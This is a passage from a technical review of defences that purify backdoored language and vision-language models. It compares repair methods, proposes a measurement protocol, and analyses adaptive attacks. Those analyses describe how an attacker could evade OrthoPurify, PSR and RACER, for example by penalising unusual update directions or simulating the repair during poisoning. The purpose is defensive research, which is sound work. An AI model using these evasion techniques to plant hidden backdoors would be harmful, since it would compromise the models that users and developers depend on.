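Language models are much larger, and a backdoor in one may not have a single location. Li and Kim (2026) investigated this in the 32-layer Llama-2-7B-Chat in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*. Each layer has attention heads and an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. Li and Kim undid the changes poisoning had made to either attention or the MLPs.

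Undoing the changes to attention left the backdoor working, while undoing those to the MLPs removed it. Undoing the MLP changes in fewer than 12 consecutive layers wasn't enough, wherever those layers were. The backdoor even survived shuffling the MLP changes between layers. When the attention changes were also undone, undoing the changes to four to six MLPs was enough to remove the backdoor, so attention seems to strengthen it without storing it. The link between trigger and response therefore has many partial copies, and repairing only a few layers would leave some intact.

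Their repair looks for MLP channels that backdoors tend to use. The defender makes six pairs of models from the suspect one. In each pair, one copy learns a new, known backdoor and the other trains only on the same clean data. Subtracting the second from the first gives a difference $\Delta_i$ for pair $i$. Any backdoor already in the suspect model is in both copies, so it largely cancels out, and what remains is mostly the effect of learning a backdoor. Each channel $j$ then receives a score:

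$$s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \lVert \Delta_{i,j} \rVert_2 + \lambda\, \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<k} \max\{0, \cos(\Delta_{i,j}, \Delta_{k,j})\}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and $\lambda$ is 0.01. The first term is high if learning a backdoor changes the channel a lot, and the second if different backdoors change it in the same direction. The defender gives the highest-scoring channels new random weights, 3% of them in the 7-billion-weight model and 8% in the 13-billion one, and fine-tunes on about 200 clean examples. These are the average attack success rates over five kinds of trigger, in per cent:

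| Model and objective | No repair | Clean fine-tuning | Li and Kim's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, insults | 28.2 | 30.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 82.0 | 82.7 | 6.7 |
| Llama-2-13B, insults | 52.4 | 52.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 84.8 | 87.8 | 26.5 |

The evidence for a signature common to all backdoors is weaker than these results suggest. In a test on one refusal backdoor, the attack success rate after repair was 10.3% when channels were scored only by the size of the change, 10.7% with the full score, and 77.0% when they were scored only by agreement between backdoors. Including agreement in the score helped the model keep slightly more of its general ability but did not help remove the backdoor.

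The method also did less well when another team, Kim and colleagues, tested it on six backdoors in each of two newer models. On average, the attacks still succeeded 37.6% of the time in Gemma-3-4B and 27.8% in Qwen3-4B.

The dummy-backdoor method from Iwahana and colleagues also plants a known backdoor, but it then trains the model to ignore that backdoor and does not use it to choose channels. Planting and removal each take 200 examples.

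The method worked on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B as well as on Llama-3.1-8B. It reduced the success rate of jailbreak backdoors to at most 3.0% on Qwen and 1.0% on Mistral, but Mistral's helpfulness score fell from about 4.6 out of 10 to between 4.0 and 4.2. *Backdoor Collapse* describes a similar method, Locphylax, which plants known backdoors and then trains the model to give normal responses. The paper reports an average attack success rate of 4.41% across several text models.

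NEEDLE, Kim and colleagues' method for known triggers, makes a more precise edit. It compares the model's average hidden states when responding to prompts with and without the trigger, which gives a backdoor direction $b$ for each layer. The four refusal directions that it protects are the columns of a matrix $R$. Then it edits the matrices through which attention and the MLP write to the hidden state:

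$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u \rVert_2^2}, \qquad u = (I - RR^\top)\, b$$

The vector $u$ is the part of the backdoor direction that doesn't overlap with the refusal directions. The edit stops the layer from writing anything along $b$ and leaves its output along the refusal directions unchanged.

Removing the backdoor component while keeping refusal fixed distorts the rest of the layer's output, and the distortion grows as the two directions overlap more. In a two-dimensional example, the refusal direction is $(1, 0)$ and the backdoor direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, so $u = (0, 0.8)$. If a layer would have written $(1, 2)$, the edited layer writes $(1, -0.75)$. The first number, which represents refusal, is unchanged, and the second has moved just enough to cancel the backdoor component. If the backdoor direction were closer to refusal, at about $(0.95, 0.31)$, the second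 number would have to be about $-3$.

This fits the results. NEEDLE cut the backdoors' average success rate from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma-3-4B and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen3-4B, while general ability fell by less than 1% in both. Backdoors that insert code stopped working entirely. Refusal backdoors were the hardest to remove because their direction largely coincides with that of the behaviour NEEDLE is meant to protect. Two of them still worked 11.5% and 15.5% of the time in Qwen3-4B.

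Protecting refusal is worthwhile. For one insult backdoor in Gemma, removing the backdoor direction without protecting refusal increased harmful responses by 14.0 percentage points. Protecting a single refusal direction reduced the increase to 11.6 points, and the full method reduced it to 5.8.

### Would the text-only methods work on multimodal models?

These language-model results all come from text-only models. The methods would be easiest to apply to a multimodal model when the trigger is a word, since the word bypasses the encoder and the projector. The defender would still need clean examples with images, and would need to check that the repair doesn't make the model worse at answering visual questions and writing captions.

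Image triggers are less predictable. If the backdoor is only in the projector, as in PSR's tests, Li and Kim's method would reset channels in a clean language model and leave the poisoned projector unchanged. NEEDLE might still stop the attack by blocking the direction that leads to the attacker's output, but it would be altering a clean part of the model to compensate for the poisoned projector.

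Nobody knows whether a dummy word would weaken an image backdoor, so the dummy-backdoor method might need dummy triggers in images as well as text. Researchers could test this by planting the same objective in two models, one triggered by a word and the other by an image patch, then trying to repair both with the same dummy word.

NEEDLE requires a trigger, which may be less of an obstacle for images because a defender could try to reconstruct one. InverTune reconstructs triggers for CLIP, but it chooses the attack's target from a list of labels. A multimodal language model can produce any sentence, so the defender would need another way to guess the target output.

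### When the defender doesn't know the location

A sensible first step is to compare each part of the suspect model with its official release. Many developers freeze the vision encoder during fine-tuning, in which case its weights should match the original exactly. If they do, and the original is trustworthy, the defender can rule out the encoder. The same check works for the language model when the developer trained only the projector.

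If several parts of the model differ from their original versions, OrthoPurify can edit all of them. The defender could use RACER against a possible trigger word. Restoring the language model's original weights is another option, but it would remove what the model learned in fine-tuning.

RACER, which doesn't need the originals, would probably miss some backdoors in the vision encoder, because it detects disturbances that start in the vectors entering the language model. Wei and colleagues never tested it on this kind of backdoor. If a backdoored encoder makes a triggered photograph of a dog look like an ordinary photograph of a mushroom, those vectors may be normal. The language model would then correctly describe a mushroom, with no unusual change between layers for RACER to suppress.

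InverTune could help check for this. On a healthy CLIP model, its reconstructed triggers worked on at most 0.17% of pictures, compared with at least 75.6% on backdoored ones. A defender could run its first two steps on the suspect encoder, paired with CLIP's original text encoder, and repair the encoder only if the reconstruction works. A failed reconstruction wouldn't prove the encoder is clean, because the attacker's target might not resemble anything on the list of labels.

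Another approach is to learn what backdoors look like in different parts of a model. *Plato's Form* (2026) presents ProtoPurify, which builds a backdoor prototype from pairs of clean and backdoored text models. It compares a suspect model with the prototype layer by layer, then suppresses only the matching components in the affected layers. Clean models resemble the prototype only weakly, so the repair barely changes them. For multimodal models, researchers would need to build prototypes from models with backdoors planted separately in the encoder, the projector and the language model.

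A defender who can't tell which part holds the backdoor could repair the encoder first, then the projector, and then the language model, because each part depends on the output of the ones before it. The projector would also get some clean training to fit it to the repaired encoder. Nobody has tested this sequence. The losses from each repair might add up, and the clean training between steps could revive a weakened backdoor.

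## How should removal be measured?

A low attack success rate isn't enough to show that a repair has removed a backdoor. The rate depends on what researchers count as a success, and it also falls when a repair breaks the model. Even if the rate is truly zero, it may rise again if someone fine-tunes the model later. Researchers also need to measure how the repaired model behaves without the trigger, whether it answers triggered inputs correctly, and how it compares with a model that had the same clean training but no repair. The evaluations of RACER, OrthoPurify and PSR each include only some of these measurements.

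### What counts as a successful attack

Most studies check the model's responses for the attacker's exact text. *BackdoorVLM* counts a refusal only if the whole response matches one fixed sentence, and it counts inserted text only if the response ends with the attacker's sentence. Yang and colleagues count their target phrase, "you have been hacked lol", anywhere in the response. A model without a backdoor would almost never write these texts by chance, but a repaired model can score zero on these tests while the trigger still affects it.

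Suppose a photograph shows two giraffes, the user asks how many there are, and the attacker wants a refusal. Three possible criteria give different results:

| Response to the triggered question | Exact target text | Any refusal | Change from the clean answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's fixed refusal | Success | Success | Success |
| "Sorry, I can't help with that." | Failure | Success | Success |
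| "There are three giraffes." | Failure | Failure | Success |
| Repeated nonsense | Failure | Failure | Success |
| "There are two giraffes." | Failure | Failure | Failure |

The exact criterion misses reworded refusals. A partial repair could plausibly produce these, and they still leave the user without an answer. Counting every refusal would catch them, but it would also include refusals the model gives for ordinary reasons. Counting every change from the clean answer catches the most, but it also includes changes that have nothing to do with a backdoor. For example, a patch can hide a giraffe in the image, and two correct answers can differ in wording.

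Wei and colleagues count a refusal attack as successful when the model produces the refusal response, but they don't say whether a reworded refusal would count. They print the answers of all 12 repaired Qwen2-VL models for one giraffe photograph, and every model gives the right number despite the trigger. Scoring all 250 triggered answers for accuracy, as Jiang and colleagues did for PurMM, would have provided much stronger evidence.

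An exact criterion can also understate an attack that has several targets. Yang and colleagues trained a backdoor with three target texts, assigning one at random to each poisoned example. Each text appeared in 20.5% to 40.6% of triggered responses, but together they appeared in 99.8%. None of the three appeared after OrthoPurify.

### False alarms

Some outputs that look like successful attacks also occur without a trigger. *BackdoorVLM* counts a jailbreak as successful if the response begins with "Sure, here is", as the compliant answers in its training data do. The original LLaVA-1.5, which has no backdoor, met this criterion on 35.6% of harmful requests. After 1% poisoning with a noise patch, the rate was 32.3% with the patch and 26.1% without it. Most of the responses counted as successes with the patch would have occurred without it, so the 32.3% rate alone overstates the backdoor's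 effect.

If $a$ is the success rate with the trigger and $f$ the false-alarm rate without it, then

$$\frac{a - f}{1 - f}$$

estimates how often the trigger causes the attacker's output where it wouldn't otherwise have appeared. This assumes that the trigger never prevents that output. For the patch, the result is 8.4%. For BadVision after OrthoPurify, where the two rates were 6.8% and 2.7%, it is 4.2%.

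False alarms also matter when a remedy damages the model. Wei's Qwen2-VL model with a combined trigger refused 10.4% of inputs containing only the patch before 4-bit quantization and 40.0% after it. For inputs containing only the word, the refusal rate rose from 74.4% to 98.8%. Quantization may have made the backdoor easier to activate, or it may have made a badly damaged model refuse more often whatever the input. The results don't include the refusal rate without a trigger, which would help separate these explanations.

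### When zero means a broken model

Remedies other than magnitude pruning can also lower the attack success rate by breaking the model. The evidence comes from the comparison methods in Yang's paper and in the PSR paper by Liu and colleagues. ANP prunes neurons that seem especially sensitive to small disturbances.

| Model, attack and remedy | Paper | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | VQA before (%) | VQA after (%) |
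|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, blended image, clean fine-tuning | Yang | 97.5 | 0.2 | 83.6 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-VL, warped image, clean fine-tuning | Liu | 93.2 | 0.0 | 80.4 | 0.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, invisible pattern, ANP | Yang | 99.2 | 0.2 | 66.4 | 18.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, VLOOD, ANP | Yang | 99.4 | 99.0 | 70.2 | 0.1 |

Judging by the attack success rate alone, the first three cases would look like almost perfect repairs. But the second model's accuracy of 0.2% is lower than it would get by answering "yes" to everything, so it had probably stopped giving usable short answers.

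The fourth model could no longer answer questions but still produced the attacker's text. It may have produced that text for every image, with or without the trigger. A false-alarm rate would help here too, by showing how often the text appeared without the trigger.

### How many triggered inputs are enough?

RACER's zeros each come from 250 triggered inputs. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a zero at 95% confidence:

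$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 250 inputs this is 1.19%. The limit falls roughly in proportion to the number of inputs:

| Triggered inputs, no successes | Highest compatible success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 |
| 250 (RACER) | 1.2 |
| 512 (OrthoPurify) | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 |
| 5,000 (PSR, captions) | 0.06 |

A 1.2% success rate can still be harmful because an attacker can often try again. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 70%.

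Nonzero results are uncertain too. RACER's worst result, 20.4%, is 51 successful attacks out of 250, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 26%. The one backdoor that worked once in 250 attempts could have a true success rate of up to 1.9%.

These limits account only for random variation in which test inputs the researchers drew. The same attack and repair could also turn out differently with another random seed in training, and testing on more images wouldn't measure that variation. None of the three papers' main tables shows the spread over repeated runs.

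### The trouble with CIDEr

CIDEr rewards captions worded like the human ones, so a model can raise its score by learning their style. In *BackdoorVLM*, the original Qwen2.5-VL scored 37.6, while its fine-tuned, backdoored versions scored about 138 despite slightly lower VQA accuracy. These versions had presumably learned to write the short captions that CIDEr scores highly.

This makes the starting score a poor baseline for a repair that involves training. Wei and colleagues applied RACER and clean fine-tuning to three healthy models, using the same 100 examples:

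| Healthy model | VQA, original | VQA, fine-tuned | VQA, RACER | CIDEr, original | CIDEr, fine-tuned | CIDEr, RACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 72.9 | 73.7 | 70.4 | 80.6 | 94.6 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | 79.4 | 79.9 | 76.9 | 114.0 | 115.3 | 109.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 78.4 | 80.6 | 75.8 | 85.9 | 91.5 | 90.0 |

After RACER, LLaVA-1.5's CIDEr score is 82.7, slightly above where it started but 11.9 points below the 94.6 it reached with clean fine-tuning alone. Part of that gap may be stylistic, because RACER's penalty could have kept the model from picking up the wording of the references. The gap could also reflect a real loss in the ability to describe images, and CIDEr can't separate the two.

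VQA accuracy is less sensitive to style, and it suggests that repair does make the models less capable. RACER lowered it by about 2.5 points in all three models, leaving it 3.0 to 4.8 points below the accuracy after clean fine-tuning. The test had only 300 questions, so each accuracy figure has a margin of error of roughly five points. Comparing answers question by question before and after repair would give a more precise estimate of the drop, because the same hard questions would count against both versions.

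OrthoPurify had mixed effects on models without backdoors. CIDEr rose from 125.2 to 133.1 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 67.6 to 70.1 for Qwen3-VL. VQA accuracy rose from 84.2% to 85.9% for Qwen3-VL but fell by four points for LLaVA-1.5, which is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' description of the degradation as negligible. Backdoor removal can't explain the CIDEr gains in these models, so whatever caused them may also account for some of the gains in repaired backdoored models.

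Liu and colleagues don't report what PSR does to a healthy model. That is an important gap for a defender who can't tell which models have backdoors. If one downloaded model in a hundred had a backdoor, a company that repaired them all would risk degrading 99 healthy models for every backdoor it removed.

### Same test, opposite results

Baseline results can differ enormously between papers even when the tests have the same name. These are the attack success rates after clean fine-tuning for LLaVA-1.5 captions, in per cent:

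| Attack | Yang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 98.4 | 99.4 |
| TrojVLM | 96.1 | 93.5 |
| VLOOD | 28.3 | 98.7 |
| Blended image | 93.16 | 0.00 |
| Warped image | 96.3 | 0.0 |
| Invisible pattern | 83.6 | 1.8 |

Two researchers worked on both papers, and the blended-image tests look almost identical. Both teams used LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same captioning dataset, the same target phrase and a faint Hello Kitty picture as the trigger. Both planted the backdoor in the projector, then fine-tuned the projector on clean data for two epochs.

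The appendices don't contain enough detail to settle the matter. Yang's team planted the backdoor with 3,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, and blended the trigger in at 10% opacity. They then fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$. Liu's team doesn't give the corresponding figures, so any of these settings could differ between the two studies.

Fine-tuning raised the clean CIDEr score from 130.0 to 137.2 in Yang's model but hardly changed it in Liu's, where it went from 124.2 to 124.0. This suggests that Liu's fine-tuning changed the model very little, so stronger fine-tuning probably doesn't explain why the backdoor disappeared. Liu's blended backdoor may have been easier to remove, for example because of a lower poisoning rate or shorter training. Running each team's fine-tuning on the other team's backdoored model would test this.

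The difference for VLOOD may have a more obvious cause. Yang's version inserts the attacker's phrase into an otherwise normal caption, while Liu's replaces the whole caption. Clean training may remove an inserted phrase more easily, as some of Wei's results also suggest.

Defences with the same name can also work differently. Yang's version of fine-pruning deletes neurons, while Liu's restores channels to their pretrained values. Against the blended trigger, Yang's version left an attack success rate of 86.9% and Liu's left 5.2%.

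These disagreements affect how good a new method looks. In Yang's test, OrthoPurify beat clean fine-tuning by 93 points. In Liu's, clean fine-tuning slightly outperformed PSR against the same trigger: its attack success rate was 0.00%, compared with 1.54% for PSR, and its CIDEr score was about three points higher. A researcher comparing a new repair with older ones has to rerun them all on the same backdoored models, because copying numbers from earlier papers could reverse the ranking.

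### Abilities that nobody checked

The main utility tests for RACER, OrthoPurify and PSR are COCO Captions and VQAv2, which cover only captions and short answers about everyday photographs and draw on the same image collection. A repaired model could do well on both and still have lost abilities that its users need.

Safety refusals are the most worrying omission, since removing a backdoor weakened them in Kim's text-only models. RACER may carry a similar risk because it trains the model to avoid sharp turns between layers, and a healthy model might need such turns to switch from answering to refusing.

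Repair may also impair the model's ability to read text in images, because reading a street sign or an invoice depends on small details that a change to the projector could blur. Caption scores can miss this damage, since a model can write "a man standing next to a sign" without being able to read the sign.

Long conversations and agent tasks are also untested. Tests that require answers of only a few words can't show whether a model loses track of an image after ten exchanges. An agent that operates a computer often has to choose the right button and write commands in an exact format many times in a row. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, a 50-step task would succeed about 61% of the time, but at 97% per step it would succeed only about 22% of the time. A two-point loss on a question-answering test could therefore matter much more in an agent, although nobody has measured how losses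 on these tests relate to losses on agent tasks.

### Does the backdoor come back?

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) argues that a defence can achieve a very low attack success rate without eliminating the backdoor, and that an attacker may be able to reactivate what remains. The paper calls resistance to reactivation "post-purification robustness" and measures it with the Retuning Attack. It also presents a more practical attack that needs only queries to the repaired model.

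Of the three repairs, only OrthoPurify has had a comparable test, in which Yang and colleagues retrained repaired models on 10 to 500 new poisoned examples. The backdoor returned slowly, which is encouraging, but any model can learn a backdoor from enough poisoned examples, and the experiment had no healthy model for comparison. If the repaired model relearned the backdoor no faster than a healthy model learned it, that would be good evidence that little of it remained, whereas faster relearning would suggest that part of it had survived.

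Later fine-tuning on clean data is a more ordinary risk, since people often adapt a downloaded model to their own task. None of the three teams tested whether their own repair survives it, even though clean fine-tuning revived many of the backdoors that Wei's team had suppressed by pruning. RACER already includes clean training, which makes the backdoor less likely to return this easily, but its consistency penalty applies only during the repair, so further training without it could bring the old behaviour back.

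### A minimum protocol

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can run only those of the following checks that use clean inputs. Before anyone relies on a new method, researchers therefore need to run the full set on backdoors they planted themselves, whose triggers they know.

1. **Train a healthy control.** Fine-tune a second model on the same data without the poisoned examples. Apply the repair to both models, and give separate copies of both plain fine-tuning on the same clean set for the same number of steps. Repeat everything, including planting the backdoor, with at least three random seeds.
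2. **Test at least 1,000 pairs of inputs.** Each pair should be identical except for the trigger. Run every model on both versions, and test each half of a combined trigger separately.
3. **Score each response in three ways.** Record whether it contains the attacker's exact text, whether it shows the attacker's intended behaviour in any wording, and whether it answers the user correctly. Report the counts with and without the trigger, with 95% confidence intervals for each seed.
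4. **Measure utility against plain fine-tuning as well as the starting model.** Compare VQA answers question by question. Report caption length next to CIDEr, and have people or a separate model check a sample of captions for factual errors. Add tests of harmful requests, harmless requests that sound harmful, and text in images. If the model will hold long conversations or act as an agent, test those too.
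5. **Try to bring the backdoor back.** Fine-tune the repaired model on 1,000 new clean examples for two epochs and repeat the trigger tests. Then train fresh copies of the repaired model and the healthy control on 10, 50 and 500 poisoned examples, and compare how quickly each learns the backdoor. If users will run a quantized version, test that version as well.
6. **Publish the settings and the models.** State the poisoning rate, trigger strength, number of examples, learning rate, training steps and trained components for both the attack and every defence. Release the backdoored models to other researchers, with harmless target text, so that they can test new repairs on exactly the same weights.

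## Would a repair survive an informed attacker or an unfamiliar backdoor?

The answer is unknown for most combinations of repair and attack. PSR removed backdoors planted by attackers who had simulated PSR during planting. OrthoPurify failed at its default setting against an attacker who knew how it worked, but succeeded at a stricter setting. Nobody has tested RACER against an informed attacker. Nobody has tested any of the three on backdoors triggered by ordinary objects in a scene, or on backdoors that an AI agent writes directly into the weights.

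### Habits of older attacks

A repair can succeed because of a feature that its test attacks share. OrthoPurify, for example, undoes fine-tuning along directions that differ sharply from those of ordinary training. Older attacks leave such directions behind because their designers had no reason to avoid them, but someone who has read the OrthoPurify paper does. An adaptive attack, designed with the defence in mind, tests whether the repair still works when the attacker tries to avoid those directions.

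The tests of PSR and OrthoPurify are also less varied than they look. Both use the same six kinds of attack, three of which (the plain patch, TrojVLM and VLOOD) use a patch as the trigger. All six alter the image artificially and have the same target phrase. RACER's tests include text triggers and two objectives, but every backdoor came from ordinary training on data that was 15% poisoned.

*BackdoorVLM* includes three attack objectives that RACER wasn't tested on: jailbreaks, concept substitution and perceptual hijack. In the last two, the model fluently describes something that isn't in the picture, which may not require the hidden states to change direction unusually sharply. CROW, the text-only method RACER builds on, did badly against jailbreaks, perhaps for the same reason.

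### Attackers who simulate PSR

PSR perturbs the projector's output channels, scores how fragile they are and restores the lowest-scoring 30% to their pretrained values. Liu and colleagues tested it against three attackers who knew this procedure and controlled the training. The first trained the projector so that the model would still answer clean inputs well under PSR's perturbations, which would make the poisoned channels look less fragile. The second also trained it so that the model would keep producing the attacker's text under those perturbations. The third repeatedly simulated the whole repair, including the restoration, and trained the backdoor to survive it.

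The tests used Qwen3-VL on captions, with 5,000 images. Before repair, the adaptive attacks worked 78.6% to 99.9% of the time. These are the attack success rates after PSR, in per cent:

| Attack | Ordinary training | Resists perturbation | Backdoor also resists | Simulates the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.90 | 0.00 | 2.08 | 0.00 |
| TrojVLM | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Warped image | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
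| Blended image | 1.70 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 2.94 |

No backdoor worked more than 2.94% of the time, and CIDEr rose after repair in 11 of the 12 adaptive cases. This is the best result against informed attackers among the three repairs.

It is slightly odd that in nine of the 12 cases, the attacker who tried to evade PSR had a lower success rate than the one who ignored it. PSR may be hard to evade, but the adaptive training may also have gone wrong. For instance, the channels that PSR finally restores may differ from those restored in the attacker's last simulation. Liu and colleagues don't report whether the backdoor survived the simulated repair during training. If it survived that repair but not the real one, the simulation was inaccurate, and a more accurate one might let the attacker do more damage.

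An informed attacker also has the easier option of putting the backdoor outside the projector, the only part PSR repairs. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the attacker could change only the projector. Yang and colleagues make the same assumption in their main tests, reasoning that anyone can compare the vision encoder and language model with the public originals. That comparison works if the publisher says those parts are unchanged, but it doesn't help much if the publisher openly fine-tuned the whole model.

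### OrthoPurify and its threshold

OrthoPurify briefly trains a clean reference and treats a direction as hijacked if it makes an angle of more than 50 degrees with the reference's directions. Yang and colleagues tested an attacker who tries to keep those angles small by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \left\lVert \Delta W \big(I - V V^\top\big) \right\rVert_F^2$$

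$L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss on the clean and poisoned examples, $\Delta W$ is the weight update, and the columns of $V$ are the reference's strongest directions. The second term is the squared size of the part of the update outside those directions. A larger $\lambda$ makes the poisoned update more closely resemble a benign one.

The test used a patch trigger on LLaVA-1.5-7B captions. The table gives results without repair and with three thresholds:

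| $\lambda$ | ASR, no repair (%) | ASR, 50° (%) | ASR, 30° (%) | ASR, 20° (%) | CIDEr, no repair | CIDEr, 50° | CIDEr, 30° | CIDEr, 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 112.7 | 105.8 | 109.1 | 112.2 |
| 0.1 | 97.7 | 95.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 122.4 | 122.9 | 119.3 | 116.2 |
| 0.25 | 99.2 | 95.3 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 122.0 | 120.1 | 117.8 | 120.3 |
| 0.27 | 93.8 | 91.4 | 10.9 | 0.0 | 123.3 | 122.8 | 124.1 | 117.1 |
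| 0.28 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 122.8 | 125.7 | 120.5 | 116.2 |

Even the mildest penalty made the default repair setting fail. With that penalty, the backdoor still worked 97.7% of the time before repair, and the model's captions scored higher than without the penalty. Repair with a threshold of 20 degrees removed the backdoor in every case. When the attacker raised $\lambda$ to 0.28, the backdoor largely failed even without repair, apparently because it depends on some directions that ordinary training doesn't use.

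The success rates are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests a test on 128 images. A measured rate of zero would then be compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%. Repeated training runs would make the sudden drop between 0.27 and 0.28 more convincing, since a single failed run could produce it.

A defender can't tell from the suspect model that its maker was trying to evade OrthoPurify, and so may not know to lower the threshold. Yang and colleagues suggest using the lowest threshold that preserves performance on clean inputs, which a defender can measure without a trigger. But their own results show that this rule could easily leave a working backdoor. With $\lambda$ at 0.27, CIDEr is 124.1 at 30 degrees and 117.1 at 20 degrees, so a defender following the rule would probably stop at 30, where the backdoor still works 10.9% of the time. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, a defender unwilling to lose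 more than two CIDEr points would stay at 50 degrees, where it works 95.3% of the time.

The safer policy is to use 20 degrees on every model and accept the loss, since a stricter threshold removes more directions, including some useful ones. It is unclear how large the loss would be on healthy models, because Yang and colleagues tested those only at 50 degrees.

OrthoPurify inspects only the ten strongest directions of the update in each weight matrix, so in a second attack, the attacker tried to hide the backdoor among the weaker directions by penalising the strength of the top ten. The penalty shrank the strongest direction by 63%, but after repair the attack worked only 7.6% of the time at one penalty strength and never at the others.

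The attack did make OrthoPurify remove more directions, 16 or 17 across the projector's two matrices instead of seven, and at the highest penalty CIDEr fell from 131.3 to 118.5. Yang and colleagues advise inspecting fewer directions if clean performance drops, but inspecting too few can let even ordinary backdoors survive. An attacker could therefore try to make a full repair reduce clean performance so much that the defender settles for a weaker one, though Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

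### RACER's untested argument

Wei and colleagues discuss adaptive attackers but don't run an adaptive attack. Their argument has three parts.

Spreading the disturbance across image and text wouldn't evade RACER, because it penalises sharp turns in each separately. But an attacker could move the disturbance to a different depth. RACER ignores the layers before its window, which starts at layer 10 or later. In the text-only model that Kulumba and colleagues traced, attention heads had gathered the information about the trigger by about layer 8. A backdoor that made its sharp turns that early and changed smoothly afterwards would give RACER less to penalise.

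Second, they point out that an attacker who suppressed the disturbance during poisoning would have to satisfy an extra constraint, which is true, but that constraint may not be hard to satisfy. The attacker in the OrthoPurify test also faced an extra constraint and still defeated the default defence with hardly any loss in attack success. A model with seven billion weights probably has many ways to connect a trigger to a fixed sentence, and nothing in ordinary poisoning favours the one that causes the least disturbance.

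A simple test would be to add RACER's own inconsistency measure on triggered inputs to the attacker's loss, plant the backdoor and then run the repair. The outcome isn't obvious, because RACER doesn't need to find a disturbance in the suspect model before it acts, and its training might disrupt even a smooth backdoor. A stronger test would simulate the whole repair while planting the backdoor, as Liu and colleagues did for PSR. An attacker could do this fairly accurately, since Wei and colleagues have published the window and text weight for each base model, and RACER uses the same values against every attack.

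The third part of the argument concerns backdoors that need the image and the text together. Wei and colleagues reply that poisoning with both can still produce a backdoor that relies mostly on one. But that result reflects their training, which left out examples pairing half of the trigger with a normal answer. *BackdoorVLM* used such examples to produce a backdoor that needed both halves.

### When the trigger is a combination

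The refusal backdoor in Qwen2-VL is the closest RACER has come to facing a true combination trigger, since it apparently needed both the patch and the word on some inputs. After RACER, neither the patch nor the word triggered the backdoor, alone or together. This is encouraging, but it is only one model, and the backdoor depended mostly on the word.

There is some reason to expect RACER to handle such backdoors, since it gives most weight to the text, and a model that sees the image first would have to combine image and text there. Wei and colleagues also propose adding a term for consistency between the image and text regions, but they neither define nor test it.

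A harder case is a trigger that combines image and text but has no fixed parts. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) uses a mismatch in meaning between the two as the trigger. For example, a question about a blue car might set it off if the car in the photograph is red. The photograph and the question are each normal by themselves. A model without the backdoor may also react to the contradiction, so some change in the hidden states would be legitimate. The mismatch could still produce a sharp turn in the text tokens, but no one has checked whether RACER removes this backdoor. PSR and OrthoPurify would probably have to edit the language model, because a projector that processes only the image can't compare it with the question.

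In the infection attack that Wang and colleagues describe in *Under the Skin*, an attacker can plant a backdoor using one kind of input and activate it using another. To build the new trigger, the attacker only needs to optimise an input through the encoder and projector for that second kind. The attack works on several model families, including Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, which RACER's tests also use.

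If the backdoor came from text, repairing the projector would leave it in the language model, and an attacker with the repaired weights could optimise a new image to trigger it. RACER is better suited to this case because it trains the language model to resist perturbations to both visual and text tokens. To test a repair against this attack, researchers would need to optimise new images against both the repaired model and a clean one, since optimised inputs can sometimes force a chosen response without any backdoor.

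### Ordinary objects as triggers

*Shadow-Activated Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) considers users who supply their own photographs and ask whatever they like. An attacker usually can't add a patch to those photographs, so in a shadow-activated attack, a particular kind of object in the scene activates the backdoor. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) presents a similar attack, in which the model inserts a fixed phrase when a chosen concept appears in the image. That paper's second attack manipulates the model's internal representation of concepts during training and causes errors even on labels it didn't target.

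Clean examples could be more useful here than against a made-up trigger word. If the trigger is a dog and the clean set contains a dog with a correct answer, ordinary fine-tuning trains the model directly against the backdoor. The chance of this depends on how common the object is. If it appears in 1% of photographs, a set of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one. For an object in 0.1% of photographs, the chance is about 10%. Even when the object is included, one or two examples may not be enough to undo the link. An attacker who picks a rare object, such as a particular company's logo, avoids most clean sets and most ordinary quality tests.

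RACER might still work if the attacker's text causes a sharp turn late in the model, but its signal is harder to verify when the trigger is an object such as a dog rather than a patch. With a patch, researchers can compare the same photograph with and without the trigger. Removing a dog also changes the correct answer, so some of the difference between the two runs is normal. A control model trained without the poisoned examples would help separate that normal difference from the backdoor's effect.

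OrthoPurify has a more specific weakness because it assumes that the backdoor uses directions that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't. Ordinary fine-tuning on photographs also adjusts how the projector represents dogs, so a backdoor triggered by dogs could reuse those directions. Its angles would then be small even if the attacker hadn't tried to make them so. PSR relies less on this assumption. Restoring even random channels weakened many image backdoors, so undoing part of the update may help whatever the trigger is, provided the backdoor is in the projector. But the backdoor could instead be in the language model, which could learn to give the attacker's output whenever a healthy projector's output indicates a dog. Researchers haven't tested any of the three repairs on these attacks.

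### Backdoors written by AI agents

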